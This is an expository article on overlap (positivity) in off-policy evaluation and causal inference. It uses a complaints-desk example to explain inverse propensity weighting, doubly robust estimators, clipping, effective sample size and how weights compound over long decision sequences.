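# Overlap and positivity: what logged outcomes can and cannot teach beyond the logging policy

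## What does it mean for logged data to cover an action?

People who hold records of past decisions often want to know what would have happened under a different policy, such as another treatment rule or another way of answering complaints. Overlap, which epidemiologists usually call positivity, holds when every action the new policy might take in a given situation had some chance of being taken in that situation when the records were made. If an action had no chance of being taken there, the records contain no outcomes for it, and any estimate must come from somewhere else. The idea began in survey sampling and became a standard assumption of causal inference. It now matters in machine learning wherever a system learns from a log instead of from its own trials.

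### The parts of a log

Each entry in a log records the situation x (what the decision-maker knew at the time), the action a, and the outcome r, a number that is higher when things went better. The logging policy, π0, is the rule that chose the actions. It may be a clinician's habits or a piece of software, and it may involve chance. The probability that it takes action a in situation x, written π0(a|x), is the action's propensity. The policy's support in a situation is the set of actions with a propensity above zero. The target policy, π(a|x), is a new rule whose results someone wants to predict, or one they hope to find.

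The value of a policy is the average outcome if that policy made all the decisions. If p(x) is the share of cases in situation x, and q(x,a) is the average outcome that action a would produce there, then

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) q(x,a).

Suppose a complaints desk has logged 10,000 cases. The desk can answer a complaint with an apology, a refund or a replacement, and the outcome is 1 if the answer resolves the complaint and 0 otherwise. To keep the example simple, we assume the desk chose its answers at random, with the same odds for every complaint.

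| Action | Propensity | Cases | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.9 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 50% |
| Refund | 0.1 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Replacement | 0 | 0 | none | unknown |

The desk's own policy has a value of 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.51, or 5,100 resolved complaints out of 10,000. Always refunding has an estimated value of 0.60, because the lottery made the refunded customers a random sample of all customers. Choosing between apology and refund with a fair coin has an estimated value of 0.55. The formula can't estimate the value of a policy that sends replacements, because the last row of the table has no resolution rate for them.

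### One outcome per case

Each of the 10,000 customers has three possible outcomes, one for each answer the desk might have given. The log holds 10,000 of these 30,000 outcomes. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) explain in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* that each unit receives only one treatment, so its response to any other is missing, and estimating causal effects is in a sense a missing data problem. At the desk, 9,000 refund outcomes and all 10,000 replacement outcomes are missing. An analyst can estimate the missing refund outcomes from the 1,000 in the log, but has no sample from which to estimate the replacement outcomes.

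Most machine learning does not have this problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) contrasts offline reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which every example comes with its correct answer. Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph contains a cat. An analyst can measure the error rate of any fixed classifier by counting its mistakes on n labelled photographs, and with probability at least 1 − δ the measured rate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true one. With 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, that is about 1.4 percentage points. The bound is the same for every fixed classifier, so the analyst can use the same labels to evaluate one devised after the photographs were collected.

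We can score a fixed rule directly from a log of decisions only on the cases where the rule's action matches the logged action. "Always refund" matches the desk's log on 1,000 cases and "always replace" on none. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) illustrate the loss of information in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* by converting ordinary classification data into this kind of log. For each example, they drew one label at random and revealed only whether it was right. In one of their datasets, which has 20,000 items in 26 classes, the drawn label would match a given classifier's choice on about 770 items.

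Choosing advertisements from a log is "not a standard supervised learning problem", according to *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010). The paper therefore lists, among the approaches that fail, training a model to predict outcomes from the logged cases and then taking the action with the highest prediction. In its example, one action occurs a million times and another a hundred times. A model that has to trade accuracy on one action against accuracy on the other will be fitted mainly to the first, even though the final choice may be the second.

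Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate the value of a given target policy, such as what the desk would have achieved by always refunding. Off-policy learning uses it to pick a policy from a set of candidates, which here means deciding how the desk should answer complaints from now on. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) points out that learning reduces to evaluation in principle, because one could evaluate every candidate and keep the best, though this would take a lot of computation. It also notes that an evaluation concerns what would have happened during the period of the log. The estimate serves as a forecast only if the cases stay the same.

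Learning requires broader coverage, because a learner compares many policies and the data must support each one. Strehl and colleagues prove a guarantee for their learning method relative to the best candidate policy whose actions all had a propensity above a chosen threshold. The method can therefore miss an excellent policy made up of rarely logged actions.

### Three conditions for reading causes from a log

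The table for the complaints desk gives shares of resolved cases. Treating those shares as the effects of apologies and refunds requires three conditions, which Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call consistency, exchangeability and positivity:

- The recorded outcome is the one that the recorded action would produce in that case.
- Nothing missing from the record influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.
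- Every action that the target policy may take in a situation had a propensity above zero in that situation.

The first condition would fail at a desk where "refund" sometimes meant cash and sometimes a voucher. The second would fail if staff reserved refunds for customers who sounded easy to please. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists the same conditions under other names, and its version of the first also requires that an action in one case not affect the outcome in another.

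The derivation in Zivich and colleagues shows where each condition enters. Write r(a) for the outcome a case would have under action a. Then

E[r(a)] = Σₓ p(x) E[r(a) | x]
= Σₓ p(x) E[r(a) | x, action a taken]
= Σₓ p(x) E[r | x, action a taken].

The first line only averages over situations. The second replaces the average over all cases in a situation with the average over those that received action a. Exchangeability justifies this step because it makes the cases that received the action representative of the others. Consistency gives the third line, which uses only quantities that a log can contain. The second line also requires overlap, because if no case in situation x could have received action a, the average over such cases is undefined.

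Whether a dataset has enough overlap depends on which policies the analyst wants to evaluate or compare. Rosenbaum and Rubin wanted to estimate the average effect of one treatment against another over a whole population, so they required every unit to have a propensity strictly between 0 and 1. To evaluate a single target policy, Zivich and colleagues, like Agarwal and Kakade, require positive propensity only for the actions possible under that policy. The desk's log therefore covers "always refund" but not "replace the product if it arrived broken, otherwise apologise".

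Overlap is a separate requirement from the absence of confounding. At the desk, a lottery chose every answer, so no hidden cause can have shaped both answer and outcome, but the value of a replacement is still unknown because the lottery never chose one. Randomised trials have the same limit. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* notes that the design of a trial guarantees each participant a non-zero probability of either treatment. If the investigators left out a third drug, no participant could receive it, even if the draw was fair.

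*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a small example. A patient's starting score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and treatment adds exactly 1 to it. There is no confounding, but nobody in the observed data receives treatment. Consider two rules for predicting the final score. The first predicts the starting score, plus 1 if the patient is treated. The second predicts the starting score for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones. Both rules fit the observed data perfectly because they differ only on treated patients, so the data cannot show which is correct. For a policy of treating everyone, the first rule predicts an average of 1.5, which is correct, and the second predicts 0.

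### Structural gaps and chance gaps

An action can be missing from the log for a given situation for two reasons. In a structural gap, the action could not have been taken in that situation. In a chance gap, it could have been taken but wasn't. Zivich and colleagues call these violations of deterministic and stochastic positivity, respectively. A structural gap is a problem of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine the quantity of interest. A chance gap is a problem of estimation from the sample at hand, and a larger sample may fill it. A larger sample helps less when the situation includes a continuous measurement, such as exact age or body mass index, because hardly any two cases are then alike.

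Some structural gaps are biological: a study of how pregnancy affects the heart cannot take everyone in the United States as its population. Others come from rules. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, uses the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Guidelines exclude them from thrombolysis, the drug treatment that dissolves clots, so hospitals that follow the guidelines have no records of such patients being treated. The boundary is not always sharp. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to patients with a recorded allergy, so the propensity is above zero, but Zivich and colleagues still regard the gap as structural. They think it takes subject knowledge to judge whether such mistakes are common enough to learn from, or whether the comparison is worth making at all.

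Analysts often cannot tell from the data alone which kind of gap they are facing. Zivich and colleagues give an invented sample in which one subgroup has 15 members, all of whom took the action under study. The sample could come from a population where members of that subgroup always take the action, or from one where each member declines it with probability 0.01. They call a researcher who draws this sample from the second population "unlucky", but the chance that none of the 15 would decline is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. The sample is therefore very weak evidence that declining was impossible.

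A fixed rule can still produce a log that covers every action. Strehl and colleagues consider a system that always shows advertisement A on one day and always shows B on the next. If both days bring the same number of visitors, drawn from the same population, the two-day log is as good on average as one from a system that tossed a coin for each visitor, and both advertisements have a propensity of 0.5. This depends heavily on the population staying the same. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod. Adding patients from the years before fingolimod was available moved the result further from that of the main analysis than any other variation the researchers tried.

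According to *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, overlap is the only one of the three assumptions that researchers can check directly against the data, at least to the extent of finding the empty cells. But the scoping review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* found that 54 of 79 studies (68%) never mentioned positivity, while 25 (32%) never mentioned exchangeability. Only 20 checked for violations of positivity, 11 of them without using the word. Studies that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, tended to omit the assumptions more often than those using an older family of epidemiological methods.

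### From survey sampling to machine learning

The condition predates all of these uses. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with surveys that are more likely to include some members of a population than others. They weighted each respondent by the inverse of the probability of inclusion, so a household with a one-in-twenty chance of selection counts for twenty. de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, explain that this mattered because it showed that unbiased estimates are possible with unequal probabilities, as long as those probabilities are known and non-zero. They must be non-zero because weighting cannot correct for households that the survey had no chance of reaching.

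Three decades later, Rosenbaum and Rubin applied the same kind of probability to treatment assignment instead of survey selection, and named it the propensity score. Their condition of "strongly ignorable" assignment requires both that there are no hidden common causes and that the propensity is strictly between 0 and 1, so it combines two of the three conditions. Researchers at internet companies then applied the method to advertising logs. Dudík and colleagues credit it to Horvitz and Thompson and call it the inverse propensity score. It weights each logged outcome by π(a|x)/π0(a|x) and is unbiased only where overlap holds.

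Jiang and Xie describe the hope that an agent might learn a good policy from the data a system already produces in normal operation, without risky trials on patients, students or customers. The more ambitious hope is that the agent would outperform the people or systems whose decisions were logged. In the complaints desk example, it would have to beat 0.51 using a log in which nobody ever sent a replacement.

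## Why can more logs not reveal the value of an action nobody took?

Suppose two versions of the complaints desk differ only in how well replacements would work. Replacements would resolve 90% of complaints in World A and 10% in World B, while apologies resolve 50% and refunds 60% in both. Always sending a replacement is the best policy in World A and the worst in World B, but a manager cannot tell from the desk's log which world the desk is in.

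To see why, consider the probability of drawing a particular log of n cases. It is the product, over all the cases, of

p(xᵢ) · π0(aᵢ|xᵢ) · p(rᵢ|xᵢ,aᵢ),

where the last factor is the probability of outcome r after action a in situation x. The two worlds differ only in that last factor, and only for replacements. Since the desk never sends one, every possible log has the same probability in both worlds, whether it contains 10,000 cases or ten billion.

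A statistical method uses only the log and perhaps some random numbers, so its results also have the same distribution in both worlds. An estimate of 0.5 for the success rate of replacements is off by 0.4 in each world, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. A Bayesian analyst who starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely will still think so after reading the log.

Asking only which world it is doesn't help either. If a method answers "World A" with probability p, it does so in both worlds, so it is wrong with probability 1 − p in World A and p in World B. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) proves the same result for an invented three-player game in which player 1 never makes one of two possible moves in the log. Two versions of the game have payoffs that differ only when player 1 makes that move, and in the worse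 case even the best test picks the wrong version half the time.

A log can contain every action many times and still not reveal a target policy's value. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) gives an example with two equally common situations, 0 and 1. The logging policy takes action 0 in situation 0 and action 1 in situation 1, and the target policy does the opposite. Each action makes up half of the log. But the log would be the same whether the actions the logging policy passes over all have an outcome of 0 or all have an outcome of 1. The target policy's value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, the lowest and highest possible values.

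*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves the same for any action with zero propensity in some share of situations. To learn the action's effect in those situations, the analyst needs either trials of it there or an assumption that relates its outcomes to those of other actions. Such an assumption might do no more than narrow the range of possible values.

### Importance weighting when overlap holds

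Importance weighting, or IPS (for inverse propensity score), needs no model of outcomes. Agarwal and Kakade build the estimator up from a single action. Take an action a in situation x, and score each logged case r/π0(a|x) if the logging policy took that action and 0 if it took another. The action occurs with probability π0(a|x), so the average score is

π0(a|x) · q(x,a)/π0(a|x) = q(x,a).

Combining these scores in the proportions π(a|x) in which the target policy takes each action gives

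V̂_IPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

To find what this estimator yields on average, we sum over the cases that can occur in the log:

E[V̂_IPS(π)] = Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a: π0(a|x)>0} π0(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] · q(x,a)
= Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a: π0(a|x)>0} π(a|x) q(x,a).

The inner sum includes only supported actions, because no other action can enter the log. Under overlap, the target policy never takes the excluded actions, so they would add nothing to the sum. The sum therefore equals V(π), and the estimator is unbiased.

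For "always refund", each refund in the desk's log gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each apology gets a weight of 0. The 600 successful refunds count as 6,000 resolved complaints out of 10,000, so the estimate is 0.60. For a coin toss between apology and refund, the weights are 0.5/0.9 for apologies and 0.5/0.1 for refunds. The 4,500 successful apologies count as 2,500 and the 600 successful refunds as 3,000, so the estimate is 0.55.

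### The bias from missing actions

Without overlap, the same sum lacks some of the terms in V(π). Let U(x) be the set of unsupported actions in situation x. Subtracting V(π) from the expected estimate leaves

bias = −Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a∈U(x)} π(a|x) q(x,a).

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives the bias as the negative of the expected outcome on the unsupported actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them.

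If a policy gives half the customers a refund and the other half a replacement, IPS gives each logged refund a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the expected estimate is 600 × 5/10,000 = 0.30. The policy's true value is 0.30 plus half the success rate of replacements, so it could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. It is 0.75 in World A and 0.35 in World B, but the expected IPS estimate is 0.30 in both.

More cases only make the estimate more precise. With 10,000 cases, its standard error is about 0.012 and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.32. With a million, the interval runs from about 0.298 to 0.302. In either world, both intervals exclude the true value. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) splits the mean squared error of IPS into squared bias and variance. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of cases, but the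 bias doesn't depend on it. If the log contains none of the target policy's actions, IPS gives an estimate of zero with zero variance, so someone who checked only the variance would see no sign of error.

Methods for controlling variance don't address this problem. The most common is clipping, which limits how large a weight can become. Strehl and colleagues clip by dividing by a threshold τ wherever the propensity is smaller than τ. The desk logged no replacements, so clipping has no replacement weights to limit, but it does change the estimate for refunds. With τ = 0.2, each refund counts 5 times instead of 10 under "always refund", and the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The estimate for "always apologise" stays at 0.50, so a learner would now prefer apologies, even though refunds work better. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) finds that clipping favours frequently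 logged actions even with infinite data.

Sachdeva and colleagues limited variance in their experiments on photographs and credit-card records by setting every logging propensity below 0.01 to zero, so no weight could exceed 100. Policies learned with IPS still got worse on both datasets as the share of unsupported actions grew.

Douglas and colleagues show that the designer of a small log can reduce total error by leaving out an action that would otherwise appear very rarely. The variance from a rare action can grow without limit, whereas the bias from omitting it can't exceed the range of outcomes. As the log grows, the variance shrinks but the bias remains.

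An analyst can at least measure how much of the target policy is missing from the log. Under overlap, the weights average 1. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that without overlap, the expected average is below 1 by the share of decisions in which the target policy takes unsupported actions. For the policy of half refunds and half replacements, 1,000 refunds with a weight of 5 give an average of 0.5 over the 10,000 cases, so half the policy is missing. This check uses only the logged propensities and doesn't measure how well the missing half would do.

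### Where zero lies on the outcome scale

IPS in effect gives every unsupported action an outcome of zero. Suppose the desk records −1 for an unresolved complaint and 0 for a resolved one, instead of 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every outcome should not change the choice of policy, but IPS now treats unsupported actions as successes instead of failures.

| Policy | True value (0 or 1) | Expected IPS estimate | True value (−1 or 0) | Expected IPS estimate |
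|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always apologise | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Always refund | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Half refunds, half replacements | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.70 to −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Always replace | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 |

"Always replace" gets the lowest possible score on the first scale, so a learner avoids it even in World A, but it gets the highest possible score on the second, so a learner picks it even in World B, where it would leave 90% of complaints unresolved. Adding a constant c to every outcome raises every policy's true value by c, but it raises the policy's IPS estimate by c times its average weight. That weight is 0 for "always replace", so its estimate does not change.

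Even under overlap, the average weight in a finite log is close to 1 but not exactly 1, and it differs between policies. *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (2020) points out that IPS learning is therefore sensitive to adding a constant to every reward. Under overlap this effect fades as the log grows, but it persists when the log is missing actions. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in one of their experiments from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, the policies learned with IPS became much worse. They also prove that, even with unlimited data, a single candidate policy that chooses unsupported actions can make IPS learning fall short of the best candidate. The shortfall can equal the full range of outcomes times the largest share of decisions that any candidate gives to those actions.

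Strehl and colleagues consider their estimator safe because it may underestimate a policy but will never drastically overestimate one. That guarantee assumes outcomes between 0 and 1. Their test on advertising data shows that a low estimate need not mean a bad policy. They trained a model to predict clicks and let it choose freely among about 880,000 advertisements. Its choice never matched the advertisement shown in any of 8,373 clicked cases, so its estimated value was 0. The model could have been choosing good advertisements that nobody had shown. The researchers had to inspect its choices to judge them implausible, because the estimate would have been 0 either way.

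Dividing the IPS estimate by the average weight removes the dependence on the zero point. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* proposes this to prevent "propensity overfitting", in which a learner improves its score by manipulating the weights instead of finding better actions. Normalization doesn't solve the problem of missing actions. For a policy of half refunds and half replacements, it gives 0.30/0.5 = 0.60, as if replacements worked as well as refunds. A policy of 99% replacements and 1% refunds also scores 0.60. A learner that starts from half apologies and half refunds can therefore raise its score from 0.55 to 0.60 by turning the apologies into replacements, with no evidence about replacements. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns of this incentive to move probability away from the data.

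### Adding a model of outcomes

The doubly robust estimator combines IPS with a model q̂(x,a) that predicts the outcome of each action:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ,a) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)] (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) }.

The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy. The second corrects that prediction using the model's weighted errors on the logged cases. Dudík and colleagues describe the model as a baseline that the estimator corrects where there is data. If q̂ = 0 everywhere, the formula reduces to IPS.

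For a supported action, the correction replaces q̂ by q on average. An unsupported action never appears in the log, so it gets no correction and the prediction stands. Assuming correct propensities and a model fitted on separate data, the bias is

Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a∈U(x)} π(a|x) [q̂(x,a) − q(x,a)].

Suppose a model predicts a success rate of 0.90 for refunds and 0.55 for replacements, which gives 0.725 for a policy that offers each half the time. Refunds succeed 60% of the time in the log, so the correction subtracts 0.15. The result, 0.575, no longer contains the model's error on refunds, but it still uses the predicted 0.55 for replacements. The policy's true value is 0.75 in World A and 0.35 in World B.

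An estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is accurate if either the model or the propensities are. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensities, so it vanishes when either is zero. If the true propensity is 0 and the analyst has estimated any positive number, that relative error is 1, and the model's error remains in full. Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that without overlap, the bias of IPS depends on how often the target policy takes unsupported actions, while the bias of the doubly robust estimator depends on the model's error on those actions. A good model can make that bias small, but the analyst can't use the log to check whether the model is good on those actions.

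### Logs from a fixed rule

A deterministic logging policy always takes the same action in a given situation. That action has a propensity of 1 and every alternative has a propensity of 0, so overlap fails for any target policy that ever chooses differently. Such logging policies are common. Besides clinical guidelines, Tamano mentions advertising systems that never show some advertisements outside set criteria. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) reports that large companies often avoid random choice because it is inefficient and risky when there are many items.

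Tanaka and colleagues give the example of a website that can show three items in six different orders but always uses the same order. A new policy would use that order 10% of the time, so the logs contain no data on the other 90% of its decisions. In their simulations with a deterministic logging policy, three standard weighting estimators had small variance but severe bias at every log size from 500 to 4,000.

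Changing the logging policy over time can help, as with the system that showed one advertisement on one day and another on the next. Langford and colleagues extend the idea to a company that rotated through several policies, choosing when to use each without regard to the situation. Its log can be used to evaluate any new policy that decides case by case which of the old ones to follow, and such a policy may do better than all of them.

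Tanaka and colleagues use a different source of randomness, users' clicks. Even if the order of a list is fixed, users may click on any item in it, so the estimator can weight each item by its probability of being clicked instead of displayed. The estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and if an item's value after a click doesn't depend on the other items in the list. The first condition can fail for items that the old policy never displayed. In a video recommendation test with ten videos, six list positions and two deterministic policies, the method had lower error than the standard estimators but was still noticeably biased.

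*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) proposes borrowing logs from other domains when an action is entirely new. The complaints desk could use the records of another branch that does send replacements, if it assumed that the two branches' customers respond alike.

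## How rare is too rare, and why do long sequences make it worse?

Suppose the complaints desk had refunded one customer in a thousand instead of one in ten. Overlap would still hold for "always refund", and IPS would still be unbiased. But a log of 10,000 cases would contain only about ten refunds. Each would get a weight of 1,000, and the estimate would depend on how those ten happened to turn out.

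### How variance grows as propensities shrink

Write w for a case's weight, π(a|x)/π0(a|x). The IPS estimate is the average of n independent scores wr, so its variance is that of a single score divided by n:

Var(V̂_IPS) = (E[w²r²] − V(π)²)/n.

For "always refund", let e be the propensity of a refund. A case scores 1/e if the customer received a refund and it resolved the complaint, which has probability 0.6e, and 0 otherwise. Hence E[w²r²] = 0.6e · (1/e)² = 0.6/e, and the variance is (0.6/e − 0.36)/n. With 10,000 cases, this gives:

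| Propensity of a refund | Weight of each refund | Expected refunds in the log | Standard error for "always refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.077 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.245 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.775 |

At a propensity of 0.001, each successful refund adds 0.1 to the estimate. A log will contain about six on average, but about 4% of logs will contain eleven or more, which puts the estimated success rate above 100%. To get back to a standard error of 0.024, the desk would need about 1.06 million cases.

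No propensity is therefore too low in itself. Whether the log can support a decision depends roughly on the propensity times the number of cases, and on how small a difference the decision requires us to detect. The true advantage of refunds over apologies is 0.10, which is about four standard errors at a propensity of 0.1 but less than half of one at 0.001. At the lower propensity, IPS would rank refunds below apologies in more than a third of logs. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with 1,000 sampled individuals and two policies. The better policy is well represented in the data and the worse one is not, and the learner picks the worse one with probability 36.5%.

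A better model of outcomes can lower the variance of the doubly robust estimator, but it can't stop the variance from growing as the propensity falls. Even with a perfect model of refunds, the chance variation in whether a refund works would remain, and the standard error would be √(0.24/(en)), which is 0.015 at a propensity e of 0.1 and 0.155 at 0.001. Liu and colleagues prove this more generally. In a given situation, the variance of a doubly robust score lies between c/e and C/e, where c and C are constants and e is the propensity of the action that the target policy prescribes.

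### Effective sample size

Analysts often want one number for how much a weighted log is worth. Suppose all outcomes are independent and have the same variance σ². The weighted average Σwᵢrᵢ/Σwᵢ then has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², while a plain average of m cases has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

For "always refund", the desk's original log has 1,000 cases with a weight of 10 and 9,000 with a weight of 0. The effective sample size, n_eff, is 10,000²/100,000 = 1,000, which is the number of refunds. For a policy that tosses a coin between apology and refund, it is 3,600. Under overlap, the weights average about 1, so n_eff is close to n divided by the mean squared weight.

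Because the formula squares the weights, a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. The desk refunds one customer in a thousand. If the target policy refunds 5% of customers and apologises to the rest, each of the ten or so logged refunds gets a weight of 50 and each apology gets a weight of 0.95. Those ten refunds reduce the effective sample size from nearly 10,000 to about 2,900.

The measure uses only the weights of logged cases, so it doesn't detect missing actions. For a policy that gives refunds half the time and replacements half the time, it is 1,000, the same as for "always refund", even though the log has no data on half of the policy's decisions. The average weight, which is 0.5 here, reveals the gap.

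### Clipping trades variance for bias

Clipping limits the weights, which lowers the variance but also lowers the estimates for rare actions, as happened with the desk's refunds. For "always refund", we can calculate how much clipping gives the best balance between variance and bias. Suppose the cap leaves each refund with a fraction t of its proper weight. The expected estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.60t, so the bias is −0.60(1 − t), and the variance is multiplied by t². If the expected number of successful refunds in the log is k, the mean squared error is smallest at about t = k/(k + 1).

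In this example, clipping helps most when the fewest successes are expected. With 600 expected successes, the best t is 0.998, and clipping barely changes the estimate. With six, the best t is 6/7, and the root mean squared error falls only from 0.245 to 0.227. With 0.6 expected successes, the error falls from 0.775 to 0.474. That is a large improvement, but the estimate is still useless, since guessing 0.5 without looking at the log would be off by only 0.1.

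Filling the gap with a model's prediction is better than filling it with zero. Liu and colleagues propose an estimator that applies the doubly robust correction where the inverse propensity is below a threshold and uses the model alone above it. They derive a formula for the threshold that minimises mean squared error, so a learner can recompute the threshold for each candidate policy. The bias then depends on the model's error on rare actions. If the model's prediction for refunds is off by 0.05, that error is smaller than the 0.155 standard error that remains with a propensity of 0.001. However, ten refunds can't show whether the model is off by 0.05 or by 0.25, so this error is harder to check than the one it replaces, which can be calculated easily.

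### More background variables, less overlap

So far a lottery has set the propensities. When people choose the actions, the analyst has to adjust for whatever influenced their choices, and the usual advice is to record as much as possible. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that the more an analyst knows about each case, the better that information predicts the action, and the closer the propensities come to 0 or 1.

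Suppose the desk's staff, rather than a lottery, choose between apology and refund, and choose each half the time. The desk records yes-or-no facts about each complaint. Each fact is true for 60% of the customers who get a refund and 40% of those who get an apology, and the facts are independent within each group. One fact predicts the staff's choice correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote among 25 facts is right about 85% of the time, and among 101 facts about 98%, so many weak predictors together can nearly determine the choice.

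Many standard methods need strict overlap, a stronger condition than overlap that requires every propensity to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η > 0. Positive propensities alone can be insufficient. If refund propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across customers, each one is positive, but the average of 1/e is infinite, and so is the variance of IPS for "always refund". D'Amour and colleagues explain that without strict overlap, no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks like 1/√n without assuming something about the shape of the outcomes.

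Strict overlap also means that no rule can guess the action correctly more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. At the desk with 101 facts, η can be at most about 0.02, so some customers must have an action with a weight of 50 or more.

The main theorem of D'Amour and colleagues limits how much the two groups can differ. Suppose each action goes to half of the cases, all propensities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the variables are uncorrelated within each group. Then the average difference between the group means, in standard deviations, is at most 2.67/√p for p variables, or 0.27 for 100 variables and 0.08 for 1,000. The desk's facts each differ by about 0.41, which exceeds the limit for 100 variables. The bound is looser for strongly correlated variables, which largely repeat the same information.

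Adjusting for more variables usually makes exchangeability (no hidden common causes) more plausible but overlap less plausible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this tension and notes that exchangeability doesn't always benefit, because adjusting for certain variables introduces bias instead of removing it.

Analysts often respond by trimming, which means dropping the cases with extreme propensities. But the share they can keep is at most the error rate of the best predictor divided by the propensity limit. With 101 facts and a limit of 0.1, they can keep at most about a fifth of the desk's cases. The result also applies only to the customers who remain, unless the effect is the same for everyone.

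D'Amour and colleagues identify situations in which extra variables do no harm. In a randomised trial, the variables carry no information about the action. Extra variables are also harmless if the action depends on only a few variables, or on a hidden type that the variables reveal imperfectly. An analyst who relies on either of these conditions must also assume that those few variables, or the hidden type, account for all the confounding. Leaving out variables that predict the action but have no bearing on the outcome may be safer. A system that randomises and records its own propensities avoids the problem, since nobody has to estimate them from background variables.

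### Weights multiply along a sequence

Many decisions come in sequences. A doctor treating a patient for sepsis adjusts the drugs repeatedly, and a complaint may take twenty messages to settle. For a sequence of H steps, the IPS weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = [π(a₁|x₁)/π0(a₁|x₁)] × … × [π(a_H|x_H)/π0(a_H|x_H)].

The estimate averages each sequence's total outcome multiplied by its weight w. It is unbiased under overlap, but even if no single ratio exceeds C, the weight of a sequence of H steps can reach C^H. Jiang and Xie show that the number of sequences needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to C^H/ε². The exponent is H rather than 2H because non-negative weights that average 1 have a mean square no larger than their maximum.

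The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a target policy that always takes one particular action in each situation. Only sequences in which the logged action matches at every step get a positive weight. If the logging policy agrees with the target with the same probability at each step, 10,000 logged sequences should contain this many full matches:

| Agreement at each step | 20 steps | 50 steps |
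|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,179 | 6,050 |
| 90% | 1,216 | 52 |
| 70% | 8 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.01 | practically none |

With 90% per-step agreement, 12% of 20-step sequences match the target policy at every step, but only 0.5% of 50-step sequences do. With 50% agreement, about one 20-step sequence in a million matches. The number of matching sequences is also the effective sample size, so a log that seems to follow the target policy closely may contain almost no evidence about it.

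Dividing by the average weight or adding an outcome model improves the estimate, but according to Jiang and Xie the dependence on sequence length stays much the same. They note that C^H stays moderate if C is at most about 1 + 1/H. For 20 steps, that is a ratio of 1.05, and 1.05²⁰ is about 2.7. So the longer the sequence, the closer the target policy has to be to the logging policy. A policy that differs from the logging policy at only two of the 20 steps is also manageable, because its weights can't exceed C².

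### Counting states instead of sequences

Jiang and Xie give an example in which this difficulty plainly comes from the method. There is one state (situation) and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step, and the target policy always takes action 1.

With 10,000 sequences of 20 steps, a full match is so unlikely that IPS will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. But the log contains about 100,000 uses of action 1, all in the same state. If each outcome lies between 0 and 1, the average outcome of action 1 has a standard error of at most 0.0016. Multiplying that average by 20 gives an estimate of the target policy's total, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

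The second calculation relies on the *Markov property*, which holds when the current state and action determine the probabilities of the outcome and the next state, regardless of how the process got there. An analyst can then combine steps from different sequences, so the data need to contain the states the target policy reaches and the actions it takes there, but not its whole sequences.

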